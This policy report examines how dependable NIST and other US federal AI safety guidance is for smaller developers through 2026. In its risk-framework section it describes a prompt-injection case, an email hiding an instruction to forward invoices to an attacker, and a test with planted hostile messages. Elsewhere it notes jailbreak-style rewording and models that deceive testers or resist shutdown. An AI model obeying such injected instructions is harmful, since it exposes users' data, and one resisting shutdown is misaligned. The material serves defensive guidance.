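# How dependable is US federal AI safety guidance for smaller developers?

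## What is federal AI safety guidance, and who writes it?

Federal AI safety guidance is advice that the US government publishes on how to test AI systems and manage their risks. It is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law. Most of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST's best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, which gives a general method for finding and handling the risks of an AI system.

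Since January 2025 the Trump administration has revoked the presidential order behind much of the guidance, told NIST to revise the AI RMF, and twice renamed the NIST center that tests advanced models. NIST still posts the original text of the framework (NIST, 2023), with a notice that a revision is in progress. Smaller developers have more reason to borrow someone else's safety procedures than large laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can write their own. Here, a smaller developer is a company or group that builds, fine-tunes (trains further for its own purpose) or releases AI models without the safety and policy staff of those laboratories.

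### Statutes, regulations, executive orders and guidance

A statute is a law that Congress passes, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The main statute for AI guidance is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021, according to FedScoop. The U.S. Code (2021), which compiles federal statutes, requires NIST's director to work to "develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. This duty applies only to NIST, and companies don't have to use the framework. Congress gave NIST two years from January 1, 2021, and NIST released the framework a few weeks late, on January 26, 2023.

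Agencies write regulations under powers granted by statute, usually after taking public comments, and regulations can bind private companies. In October 2022, for example, the Commerce Department issued rules that required exporters to get a license before sending the most advanced AI chips to China. Federal policy on testing AI models has been much looser. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as resting largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, and left open whether Congress should require testing before release.

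Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes executive orders as instructions from the president to officials of the executive branch. Any later president can revoke them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It requires agencies to set up a process that asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The agencies have deadlines, but developers may decline to take part.

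Guidance does not bind private parties. The AI RMF is the leading example for AI. According to FedScoop, a bipartisan House task force on AI concluded in 2024 that the AI RMF gives only a theoretical baseline and is "not a standards document". Engineers can't check a product against it and report a pass or fail, as they can with a technical standard.

### The laboratory and the Center

Two parts of NIST produce most of the federal AI safety guidance a developer would read. A March 2026 briefing for NIST's outside advisers presented them side by side (NIST, 2026). The Information Technology Laboratory, one of NIST's long-standing research laboratories, works on technical standards and ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, and it hosts the AI RMF on its web pages. The other, a much newer body, tests advanced models, especially for national security risks, and serves as industry's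 main contact in the government.

That younger body has had three names. The government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. By late November 2026, its own page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This report calls it "the Center" under all three names. Its work overlaps somewhat with the laboratory's because it also writes guidelines, mostly on how to run an evaluation, so a developer looking for advice has to check both.

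In an executive order of September 29, 2026, President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. By the next day, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, though the menu on it still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some other agencies still using "AI" in December, so anyone searching for federal guidance now needs both terms.

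### One risk, taken through the AI RMF

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), divided into 72 numbered subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as a documented test or a named person in charge.

A six-person company might fine-tune an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and sell it as an office assistant that reads a customer's email and can send replies and files. One risk is hijacking, also known as prompt injection. A stranger could hide an instruction in an email to the customer, such as to forward the last ten invoices to some address, and the assistant would follow it.

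The Govern function concerns the company more than the model. The founders write down who is responsible for this risk (Govern 2.1), accept responsibility for the decision to ship (2.3), and plan for a failure in the third-party model they use (6.2). A company this size may be able to fit all of that on one page.

Under Map, the company records what the assistant is for and who will use it (Map 1.1), how much risk it will tolerate (1.5), and which components come from outside (4.1). These include the base model, and the company may know very little about how it was trained. The company then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact (5.1). Attempts are likely, since anyone who knows a customer's address can make one, and the damage could extend to everything in the mailbox. NIST intends this work to inform a first decision on whether to go ahead. The founders could drop the sending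 feature at this point, which would remove most of the problem.

The founders keep it, so they have to carry out the framework's Measure function. The company tests the assistant's security (Measure 2.7) in conditions close to real use (Measure 2.3). It fills a dummy mailbox with ordinary messages, plants 200 hostile ones, and counts how many the assistant obeys. If the assistant obeys 14, or 7%, whether that is acceptable depends on the tolerance the founders wrote down earlier, because NIST's framework provides neither the test messages nor a pass mark.

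The 7% may also be unreliable. The Center has run the same kind of test on a far larger scale, with a replica of Google's office software and thousands of generated files. NIST warned in the March briefing that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model holds up against an attacker who adapts. Six people who write their own 200 attacks and stop there will probably get a result that makes their system look safer than it is. The Center has released its improved test code openly, which helps companies that know to look for it.

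In the Manage function, the company acts on the result. NIST lists four responses (Manage 1.3): mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The founders mitigate it by making the assistant ask the customer before it sends anything to a new address, and they rerun the test. They document the risk that remains for customers (1.4) and give someone the means and authority to switch the assistant off (2.4). They also monitor the base model (3.2), because a new version or a newly published attack can invalidate the old test result. When that happens, they go back to mapping and measuring.

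The framework gives a sensible order of questions, but users must work out nearly all the answers themselves. NIST acknowledges that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Two kinds of companion document are more specific. The AI RMF Playbook suggests concrete actions for the subcategories, and a profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. NIST published its profile for generative AI, which produces text and images, on July 26, 2024, according to the security company NordLayer's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*.

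### Why a smaller developer would want this

The guidance is free and public, and it saves smaller developers work. A large laboratory pays people to decide what could go wrong with a model, which tests to run and what to write down, while a company of six can start from NIST's list. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House Oversight Committee hearing that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and contained many recommendations that Moveworks follows, according to News From The States. This is only one executive's account, given to legislators, but it describes the kind of use NIST had in mind when it called the framework suited to organizations of all sizes.

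NIST's guidance is an imperfect fit for small developers. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A company of six may have no such person and no money to hire one. NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, but choosing well takes some of the expertise that the company lacks.

Published documents also matter more to a small company because it is less likely to get other help from NIST. The Center has agreements with a few frontier laboratories that, according to NIST, let it share confidential evaluation results to help them improve their safeguards, but a developer without such an agreement gets only what NIST puts on its website.

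The subject matters because companies outside the small group of leading laboratories increasingly build capable models, and some publish the weights. NIST lists the Center's evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. The Center has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights that June. Anyone with modest computing resources can adapt an open-weight model and release the result without knowing what hijacking is.

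The Center has also found Chinese models considerably more vulnerable to hijacking than American ones. It is not a disinterested judge, because it has a mandate to track competition with China. But if the finding is right, a developer that builds on one of these models inherits a weakness it may never think to test for. The other half of the worry, that safety knowledge is thinner outside the leading laboratories, is harder to document. It is mostly inferred from staffing, since people at a company with no safety staff have to learn about safety in the time left over from their other work.

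### Five tests of dependability

A document can be dependable in one sense but not in another. The simplest sense is *availability*, which means that the document stays online and a developer can still find the version it worked from. *Stability* means that the content stays the same. If NIST dropped or rewrote Measure 2.7, the company of six would have to go through its records again, even if the assistant had not changed.

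*Currency* means that the guidance keeps up with the technology. Guidance on hijacking shows how hard this can be. NIST finished the AI RMF in January 2023, when few commercial products could send an email on their own. In March 2026, NIST still listed guidelines on the security of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) as upcoming. Keeping guidance current also conflicts with keeping it stable, and Congress created that conflict when it told NIST to update the framework periodically. Developers can reasonably hope, at most, that changes will come with notice and for technical reasons.

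*Independence* means freedom from political pressure. NIST belongs to a cabinet department, so elected officials will always have a say in what it works on. Its independence depends on whether they also decide what its documents contain. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, is a test case because it instructed NIST to remove certain topics from the AI RMF.

The last is *recognition*, which means that courts, customers and regulators treat the guidance as evidence that a developer took care. This can give a voluntary document considerable legal weight even if NIST doesn't change it. In *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the law firm Morrison Foerster told clients that NIST publications often become standard industry practice, and that investigators and prospective buyers may measure a company against them. It cited the Federal Trade Commission,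 which had compared security lapses in its enforcement cases with NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework. State legislatures have since begun to point AI developers toward the AI RMF or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as Fryc describes in *Incentives or Obligations?*

### Timeline, January 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 26, 2023 | NIST publishes AI RMF 1.0 | NIST |
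| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2023 | The government announces the Center, as AISI | EA Crux Project |
| July 26, 2024 | NIST publishes the generative AI profile | NordLayer |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2025 | The Center becomes CAISI | EA Crux Project |
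| July 23, 2025 | The White House releases the AI Action Plan | NIST |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Congressional Research Service |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence"; the Center becomes CAISSI that autumn | Stanciuc, NIST |
| December 2026 | A Center draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift" is open for comment until February 22, 2027 | NIST |

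## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 undo?

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, he ended a set of instructions to federal agencies, including NIST. Most of the guidance NIST had already finished under the order stayed in place. The revocation did the most damage to plans to make parts of the guidance compulsory, and to NIST AI 800-1, an unfinished document on the misuse of powerful models that was the closest thing to a manual for developers.

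### What the order required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave NIST 270 days to write two companion documents and a set of guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. One companion was to the AI RMF, for generative AI. The other was to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer security holes. On the day of the deadline, July 26, 2024, NIST released both companions in final form and a first draft of its guidelines on misuse. It also released Dioptra, free software for testing AI systems against attacks, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

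None of those documents bound companies, but the order's reporting requirement did. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had to collect reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", so guidance that was otherwise voluntary would have set the terms for part of a mandatory report.

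Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would take about twelve days at full speed to reach the model threshold, and real clusters run well below full speed. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would never come near the model threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the duty could have applied to a small specialist group.

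The order also set out a way to make the AI RMF compulsory in part of the economy. The Department of Homeland Security had to work the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The national security adviser and the White House budget office then had to coordinate steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines.

Separate rules covered federal agencies' own use of AI. In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued two memos, M-24-10 on how agencies use AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it. The memos bound agencies and affected developers only through government contracts.

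### Two orders in four days

Executive Order 14148, signed on January 20, 2025, revoked Executive Order 14110 in one line, the fifty-ninth entry in a list of 78 orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the full text of Executive Order 14148 and a letter of March 17, 2025, in which Trump confirmed the revocation to the Speaker of the House. The reasons given in Executive Order 14148 concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and the order mentions AI only in the title of Executive Order 14110.

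Executive Order 14179 followed on January 23, and official documents differ on which of the two orders revoked Executive Order 14110. Trump's December order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), credits Executive Order 14179. But Executive Order 14179 itself describes Executive Order 14110 as already revoked, and the U.S. Code note reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* credits the earlier order, Executive Order 14148, which is the one to cite for the revocation.

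Trump's Executive Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order for obstacles to a new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the policy, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Until those changes were final, they had to grant whatever exemptions they could. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names only the two budget office memos for revision, with a deadline of 60 days. The order left officials to decide what to do with everything else, including every NIST document.

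### The case for revoking it, and the reply

The administration complained that existing federal AI policy was burdensome and ideological. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called existing AI policies barriers to innovation and said that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By December 2025 he was describing the Biden order as an attempt to "paralyze" the industry. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that the incoming team had signaled during the transition that it would repeal the Biden order, over concerns that it stifled innovation.

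The burden complaint is weak if it is about small companies, because NIST's documents were voluntary and the general reporting threshold was far above what those companies could reach. It is stronger if it is about where the order was heading, since Biden had told officials to start turning guidance into mandates for critical infrastructure. The ideology complaint has some basis in the text. One of the order's eight principles commits AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and whether that is a fault or a merit is a political question. But the complaint has little bearing on the security documents, such as AI 800-1, which is about weapons, cyberattacks and abusive imagery.

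Critics replied that the order had helped agencies adopt AI safely. In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed to the time agencies had already spent developing guidance. How much of that work was wasted varied widely between products.

### What became of each product

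| Product | State before the change | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final, July 2024 | Left standing |
| Secure development profile (NIST SP 800-218A) | Final, July 2024 | Left standing |
| Misuse-risk guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) | Second public draft, January 2025 | Never finished |
| Reporting rule for large models and clusters | Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Never finished |
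| Budget office memo on agency use of AI (M-24-10) | In force from March 2024 | Replaced by M-25-21, April 2025 |
| Budget office memo on buying AI (M-24-18) | Issued in fall 2024 | Replaced by M-25-22, April 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) | In force from October 2024 | Replaced by NSPM-11, June 2026 |
| Labor Department guide on AI in hiring by federal contractors | Published April 2024 | Withdrawn, 2025 |
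| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) documents on hiring software | Published 2022 and 2023, before the order | Withdrawn, January 2025 |

The revocation affected the two finished NIST profiles least. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* page, last updated in March 2026, marks the Biden order as rescinded and lists the statutes that still direct NIST's AI work. Developers can still use the generative AI profile, though the framework it builds on is under revision.

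The budget office issued its replacement memos on April 3, 2025, about ten days late. They kept more of the old system than the talk of removing barriers suggested. The 2024 memo set special requirements for AI that affected people's rights or safety. M-25-21 merges the two categories into "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test these systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and keep people in charge of them.

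Commerce's proposed rule would have required quarterly reports from companies above the computing thresholds. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order, and the revocation ended the presidential instruction behind it. The nearest current equivalent is the voluntary early-access process under Executive Order 14409.

The employment documents fared worst. In late January 2025, the EEOC, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, took its AI documents off its website. They had explained how civil rights and disability law apply when an employer uses software to screen applicants. The EEOC wrote them before Executive Order 14110 existed, so revoking that order can't have removed their basis. The Labor Department's guide for contractors was based on Executive Order 14110, but it also relied on a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, which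 Trump revoked on January 21, 2025.

This may be the most awkward outcome in the table for a small company that sells hiring software. The statutes behind the EEOC documents have not changed, so the company's customers can still be liable if the software discriminates, but the company has lost the government's plain-language explanation of how to avoid that.

### NIST AI 800-1, the guidelines on misuse

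The Center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, released the second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation. The draft covers deliberate misuse, not accidents. Its examples include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent.

The draft has seven objectives, divided into 20 practices. Each practice has recommendations and a list of records that would show a developer had followed it. The objectives roughly follow a model's life cycle, so they are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a laboratory of twelve people plans to train a 30-billion-parameter coding model and publish the weights. Such a model might be good at finding security holes in other people's software.

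*Objective 1, identify the risk,* starts before training. The laboratory looks at released models of similar ability ("proxy models") to see what they can do and how people have misused them. It then writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and the resulting harm. Finally, it estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

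Those estimates cover only *marginal risk*, the risk that the new model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. If three comparable coding models are already free to download, a fourth adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming a developer for dangers it didn't create, and it favors small laboratories, which usually release models behind the frontier. But every release raises the baseline for the next one, so many releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot, without any developer having to account for the total.

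Under *Objective 2, plan,* the laboratory should match safeguards to the abilities it expects and decide in advance what to do if later tests show that the safeguards are inadequate. *Objective 3, protect the model from theft,* is qualified by the words "if necessary". A laboratory that intends to publish its weights has less reason to guard them, at least once it has decided that publication is safe. The Center advises any other developer whose safety case depends on keeping the model secret to go ahead only if it can do so.

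*Objective 4, measure,* is the most technical. The laboratory can begin with cheap automated tests, and may not need more expensive ones if these show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers should try to get the best performance out of the model, for instance by improving the prompts or fine-tuning it, because an attacker would do the same. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards with at least as much information as an attacker would have, including the weights if the model is open-weight.

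Under *Objective 5, mitigate,* the developer should judge the risk that remains after its safeguards, and change or delay the release if that risk is too high. The Center suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a wider one where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain. *Objective 6, monitor and respond,* covers the period after release and includes a plan for incidents, rewards for people who find flaws, and a published promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who act in good faith. Under *Objective 7, disclose,* the developer should regularly publish reports on the risks and how it handles them, and share verified incidents with others.

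All this is much more specific than the AI RMF, though it still sets no limit on acceptable risk. The Center also acknowledged that current safeguards are often brittle, and that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once someone rewords them.

#### What changed in the second draft

The Center received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it responded by adding an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk and two long appendices that apply the guidelines to chemical and biological risk and to cybersecurity. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, added advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores, and revised the text so that developers of open models could apply it proportionately.

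Some of this addressed complaints from industry. SIIA, a trade association of software companies, had asked the Center to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The second draft partly does this in a footnote, which acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully at present. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted more caution, also used its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) to welcome the supply-chain guidance as an important refinement. The draft was in fairly good shape by the standards of AI policy when work on it seems to have stopped.

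#### Smaller and open-weight developers

The draft contains little guidance specific to developer size. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that implementation "may vary depending on the size and resources of the developer", but the draft's main list of practices has no reduced version for small teams. The twelve-person laboratory could manage the threat profiles and the cheap tests, but it would struggle to assemble an independent red team with resources comparable to a serious attacker's. The Center also warns that organizations may lack the expertise to judge some risks, especially chemical and biological ones.

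Many smaller developers don't train models from scratch. The six-person company with the email assistant, for example, is what the Center calls a downstream adapter. The Center advises adapters to start from whatever the original developer has shared about misuse, then pay particular attention to Objectives 5 and 6. If the original developer has shared little useful information, the adapter has to do much of Objective 1 itself.

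The definition also excludes any model with fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The Center acknowledged that many smaller, specialized models can be misused too, and that parameter counts have "an uncertain relationship" to what a model can do. A developer with a small but capable model should probably use the guidelines anyway.

The Center's most useful advice on open weights is about timing. A developer has almost no way to take a model back once people have downloaded it, so the Center suggests offering it first as an online service, where the developer can monitor use and shut the service off, and publishing the weights later. It also suggests training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and a channel for reports of misuse so that the developer can work with hosting sites against harmful versions. Because the safeguards are brittle, preventing misuse still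 depends mostly on the decision to publish.

#### Whether NIST ever finished it

Comments on the second draft of AI 800-1 closed on March 15, 2025, and no final version has appeared. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated in January 2025, still listed AI 800-1 as a second public draft when it was archived in March 2026. In early December 2026, the Center's news list showed no version after the second draft, although NIST had already published AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 in the same series. There is also no sign that NIST formally withdrew the draft.

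On November 24, 2026, the Center opened comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separately numbered document that returns to part of the subject. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help, so the document overlaps with Objective 4. It is also only a draft. A developer can still follow AI 800-1 because its advice is good, but it would be wrong to tell a customer or a court that the document represents NIST's settled view.

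### The national security memorandum

The Center cited three sources of authority for AI 800-1: the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Executive Order 14110, and a national security memorandum that Biden signed on October 24, 2024, known as NSM-25. The memorandum directed the Center to issue guidance for developers on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks. Trump's January 2025 orders did not revoke it, but one of them, Executive Order 14148, gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

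The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that a June 2026 memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, on the grounds that NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* identifies the replacement as NSPM-11. The new memorandum directs officials to write new rules for AI in national security systems and, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Most of it will hardly affect a smaller developer that doesn't sell to the military or the intelligence agencies.

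Opinions differ on what the replacement memorandum means. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dates it to June 5 and dismisses its language about constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it alongside Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, and sees the administration becoming more careful about advanced AI. Both could be right, because a government can want more control over the most powerful models and fewer limits on its own use of them.

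A presidential instruction to write guidance like AI 800-1 stayed in force for more than sixteen months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but NIST still did not finish the document. Losing the order therefore can't be the whole explanation. A change in what the Center's leaders wanted it to work on seems more likely. Of the three authorities the Center cited in January 2025, only the 2020 statute remains.

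## What is changing in the AI Risk Management Framework?

Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect the text of the AI RMF, which NIST had published nine months before President Biden signed the order. But according to NIST, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to revise version 1.0 to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". More than sixteen months later, NIST has not published any revised text.

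If NIST applies the instruction narrowly, developers will have almost nothing to change. Even a very broad reading would affect only about five of the framework's 72 subcategories, and none of those on security, safe failure or shutdown.

### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework* but seems not to have published a draft or timetable by early December 2026. In June, the only line about the revision on the framework's page was "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised", and version 1.0 was still available there for download. By August, NIST had added on a companion site that a revised version was in progress, but it gave no date in either place. In November, the main page of NIST's AI program, which NIST had updated on September 30, had an invitation to comment on a different draft and nothing about a new framework.

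Deleting some phrases from a document of about 40 pages does not take sixteen months. The delay may mean that NIST is preparing a larger rewrite or that the job is a low priority, but nothing NIST has published shows which.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sets out a numbering system under which a major revision would become 2.0 and a minor one 1.1. A version control table is supposed to list every change with its date and a description. NIST also expected to hold a review, with formal input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

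The rules are looser about consultation. NIST wrote version 1.0 after a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It also listed regular updates through "an open, transparent process" among the framework's aims. That aim doesn't commit NIST to a particular procedure, so it could probably make the deletions, call the result 1.1, and add a line to the table without consulting anyone.

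### Counting the passages

Outside its figures, version 1.0 does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" appears once in the title of Govern 3, a category within the Govern function, and once in an appendix, in a list of people who might help design an AI system. None of the 72 subcategories contains any of the three terms.

Following the instruction literally would therefore mean removing two phrases. The White House presumably wanted more removed than that, so the broader count below treats each paragraph, list item, box or table entry as one passage and excludes figures and section headings. Sixteen passages recommend diverse teams or diverse input, or mention equity or inclusion. Twelve concern the natural environment, the planet or sustainability. Three passages fall into both groups, so the total is 25. About 20 more mention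 bias or fairness, which the instruction doesn't name but some officials may regard as the same subject.

| Reading of the instruction | Passages in AI RMF 1.0 | Subcategories affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the three named terms | 2 | None, though Govern 3 would need a new title |
| Diversity, equity, inclusion and the environment in general | 25 | Govern 3.1, Map 1.1, Map 1.2, Measure 2.12 |
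| All of that, plus bias and fairness | About 45 | The same four, plus Measure 2.11 |

### Passages that carry no practice

Of the 25 passages, 20 are in the explanatory text and the appendices. In the opening paragraph, for example, NIST lists fields that AI could transform, ending with "the environment and our planet". Removing that phrase would not change what any developer does. The same is true of a box that quotes an international definition of sustainability, and of two mentions of environmental groups as outsiders who might advise on AI risks.

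The framework's definition of safety mentions the environment, but this has nothing to do with climate change, and a careful editor would leave it alone. NIST took the definition from an international technical specification, under which a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Someone editing by keyword search might cut the last item. The definition would then no longer match its source or clearly cover a control system that spills chemicals into a river.

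### Passages that carry one

Under Measure 2.12, developers assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing a model. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model might record its computing hours and estimate the electricity used. This is a small task at that scale, and the company would probably stop doing it if the subcategory were removed.

Two subcategories concern who takes part in decisions. Govern 3.1 recommends a team that is diverse in, for example, demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. If "demographics" were removed, most of that list could stay, and so could the useful habit of having someone other than the engineers look at the decision. A company of six can do that by asking a lawyer or a customer, even though it can't do much about its demographics. Map 1.2 is more explicit about demographic diversity and also asks developers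 to document who participated.

Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, would be the most serious loss. NIST distinguishes bias that comes from institutions, from statistics and from human thinking, and notes that each can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. Statistical bias often comes from an unrepresentative sample. If a company trains software for screening job applicants on the records of an employer that hired mostly from two universities, the software may underrate good applicants from elsewhere. Comparing its error rates across groups of applicants is an ordinary test of whether the product works.

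Sellers of hiring software already no longer have the EEOC's explanations of how discrimination law applies to them. If Measure 2.11 were also removed, they would still have Govern 1.1, under which a company works out and documents its legal obligations. Most of them would then end up running the same tests, with less guidance on how to do so. NIST also has a separate publication on AI bias, Special Publication 1270, which the instruction does not mention.

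These changes would barely affect the six-person company with the email assistant. It used 13 subcategories to deal with the risk of hijacking, from naming someone responsible to monitoring the base model. Only one of them, Map 1.1, contains any of the affected wording, the phrase "and the planet" at the end of a list of those an AI system might affect.

### The generative AI profile

The word missing from version 1.0 appears in its companion profile on generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). As NIST reports it, the instruction covers the AI RMF 1.0 and does not mention the profile. But the profile has the framework's name in its title, and NIST numbers the framework and its companions as one generation, so officials could easily decide that the profile has to change too.

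Three of the profile's 12 risks are exposed to the changes. The first is *information integrity*, which includes large-scale "dis- and mis-information campaigns" as well as content that blurs fact and opinion or hides uncertainty. The second is *environmental impacts*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) highlights the profile's estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. This is about the closest the guidance comes to discussing climate change. The third is *harmful bias or homogenization*, which includes models that work worse for some groups or in some languages.

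For a developer, information integrity probably matters most of the three. The working group that advised NIST on the profile focused on four subjects, including content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from. A small company that sells an image generator might attach such records to its output, which would help against fraud and impersonation as much as against political falsehoods. NIST could remove the word "misinformation" and still keep the guidance on provenance, but removing the whole information integrity risk would leave the company with one less reminder to consider a foreseeable misuse of its product.

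The line between misinformation and *confabulation*, the profile's term for confident but false output, is also a little unclear. NIST's example is an invented summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Under a loose definition of misinformation, a doctor who passes that summary on is spreading it. Nothing suggests that the White House wants to remove references to confabulation, though, and most developers would see it as a basic product quality problem.

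### Dangerous capabilities, security and human control

None of the strongest safety provisions in version 1.0 contains the disputed terms. Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises developers to safely stop building and deploying the system until they adequately control the risks. Measure 2.6 covers regular safety evaluation and whether the system can fail safely, and Measure 2.7 covers security. Manage 2.4 covers giving someone the means and the responsibility to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The instruction does not cover the profile's risks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or on hacking either.

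Govern 3.2, on defining people's roles in the oversight of AI systems, is at risk because it belongs to Govern 3, the category with diversity, equity and inclusion in its title. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would also delete this provision on human oversight. That would remove part of the basis for Map 3.5, which has developers set up oversight in line with the policies they wrote for the Govern function. NIST can avoid this by changing the title instead, and its staff would surely notice the problem. Still, Govern 3.2 is a good provision to check first in any new version.

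These provisions are safe from the deletions, but they cover little. Version 1.0 has nothing on models that deceive their testers or resist being switched off. In the profile, NIST deliberately left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. It also reported research finding that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. NIST limited that finding to the models of the time, and nobody should apply it to a model released in 2026. For a developer who worries mainly about dangerous capabilities, the lack of new material is a bigger problem than the deletions.

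### Is this neutral editing?

One argument for the deletions is that NIST is a measurement agency, and that politically contested language gives half the country a reason to distrust the rest of the document. Govern 3 is decent evidence for this, since it prioritizes a type of workforce policy and NIST offers no measure of whether that policy reduces risk. NIST also asserts twice in version 1.0 that diverse teams share ideas more openly, without citing a study. That claim may well be true, but it is a different kind of statement from "test the system's security".

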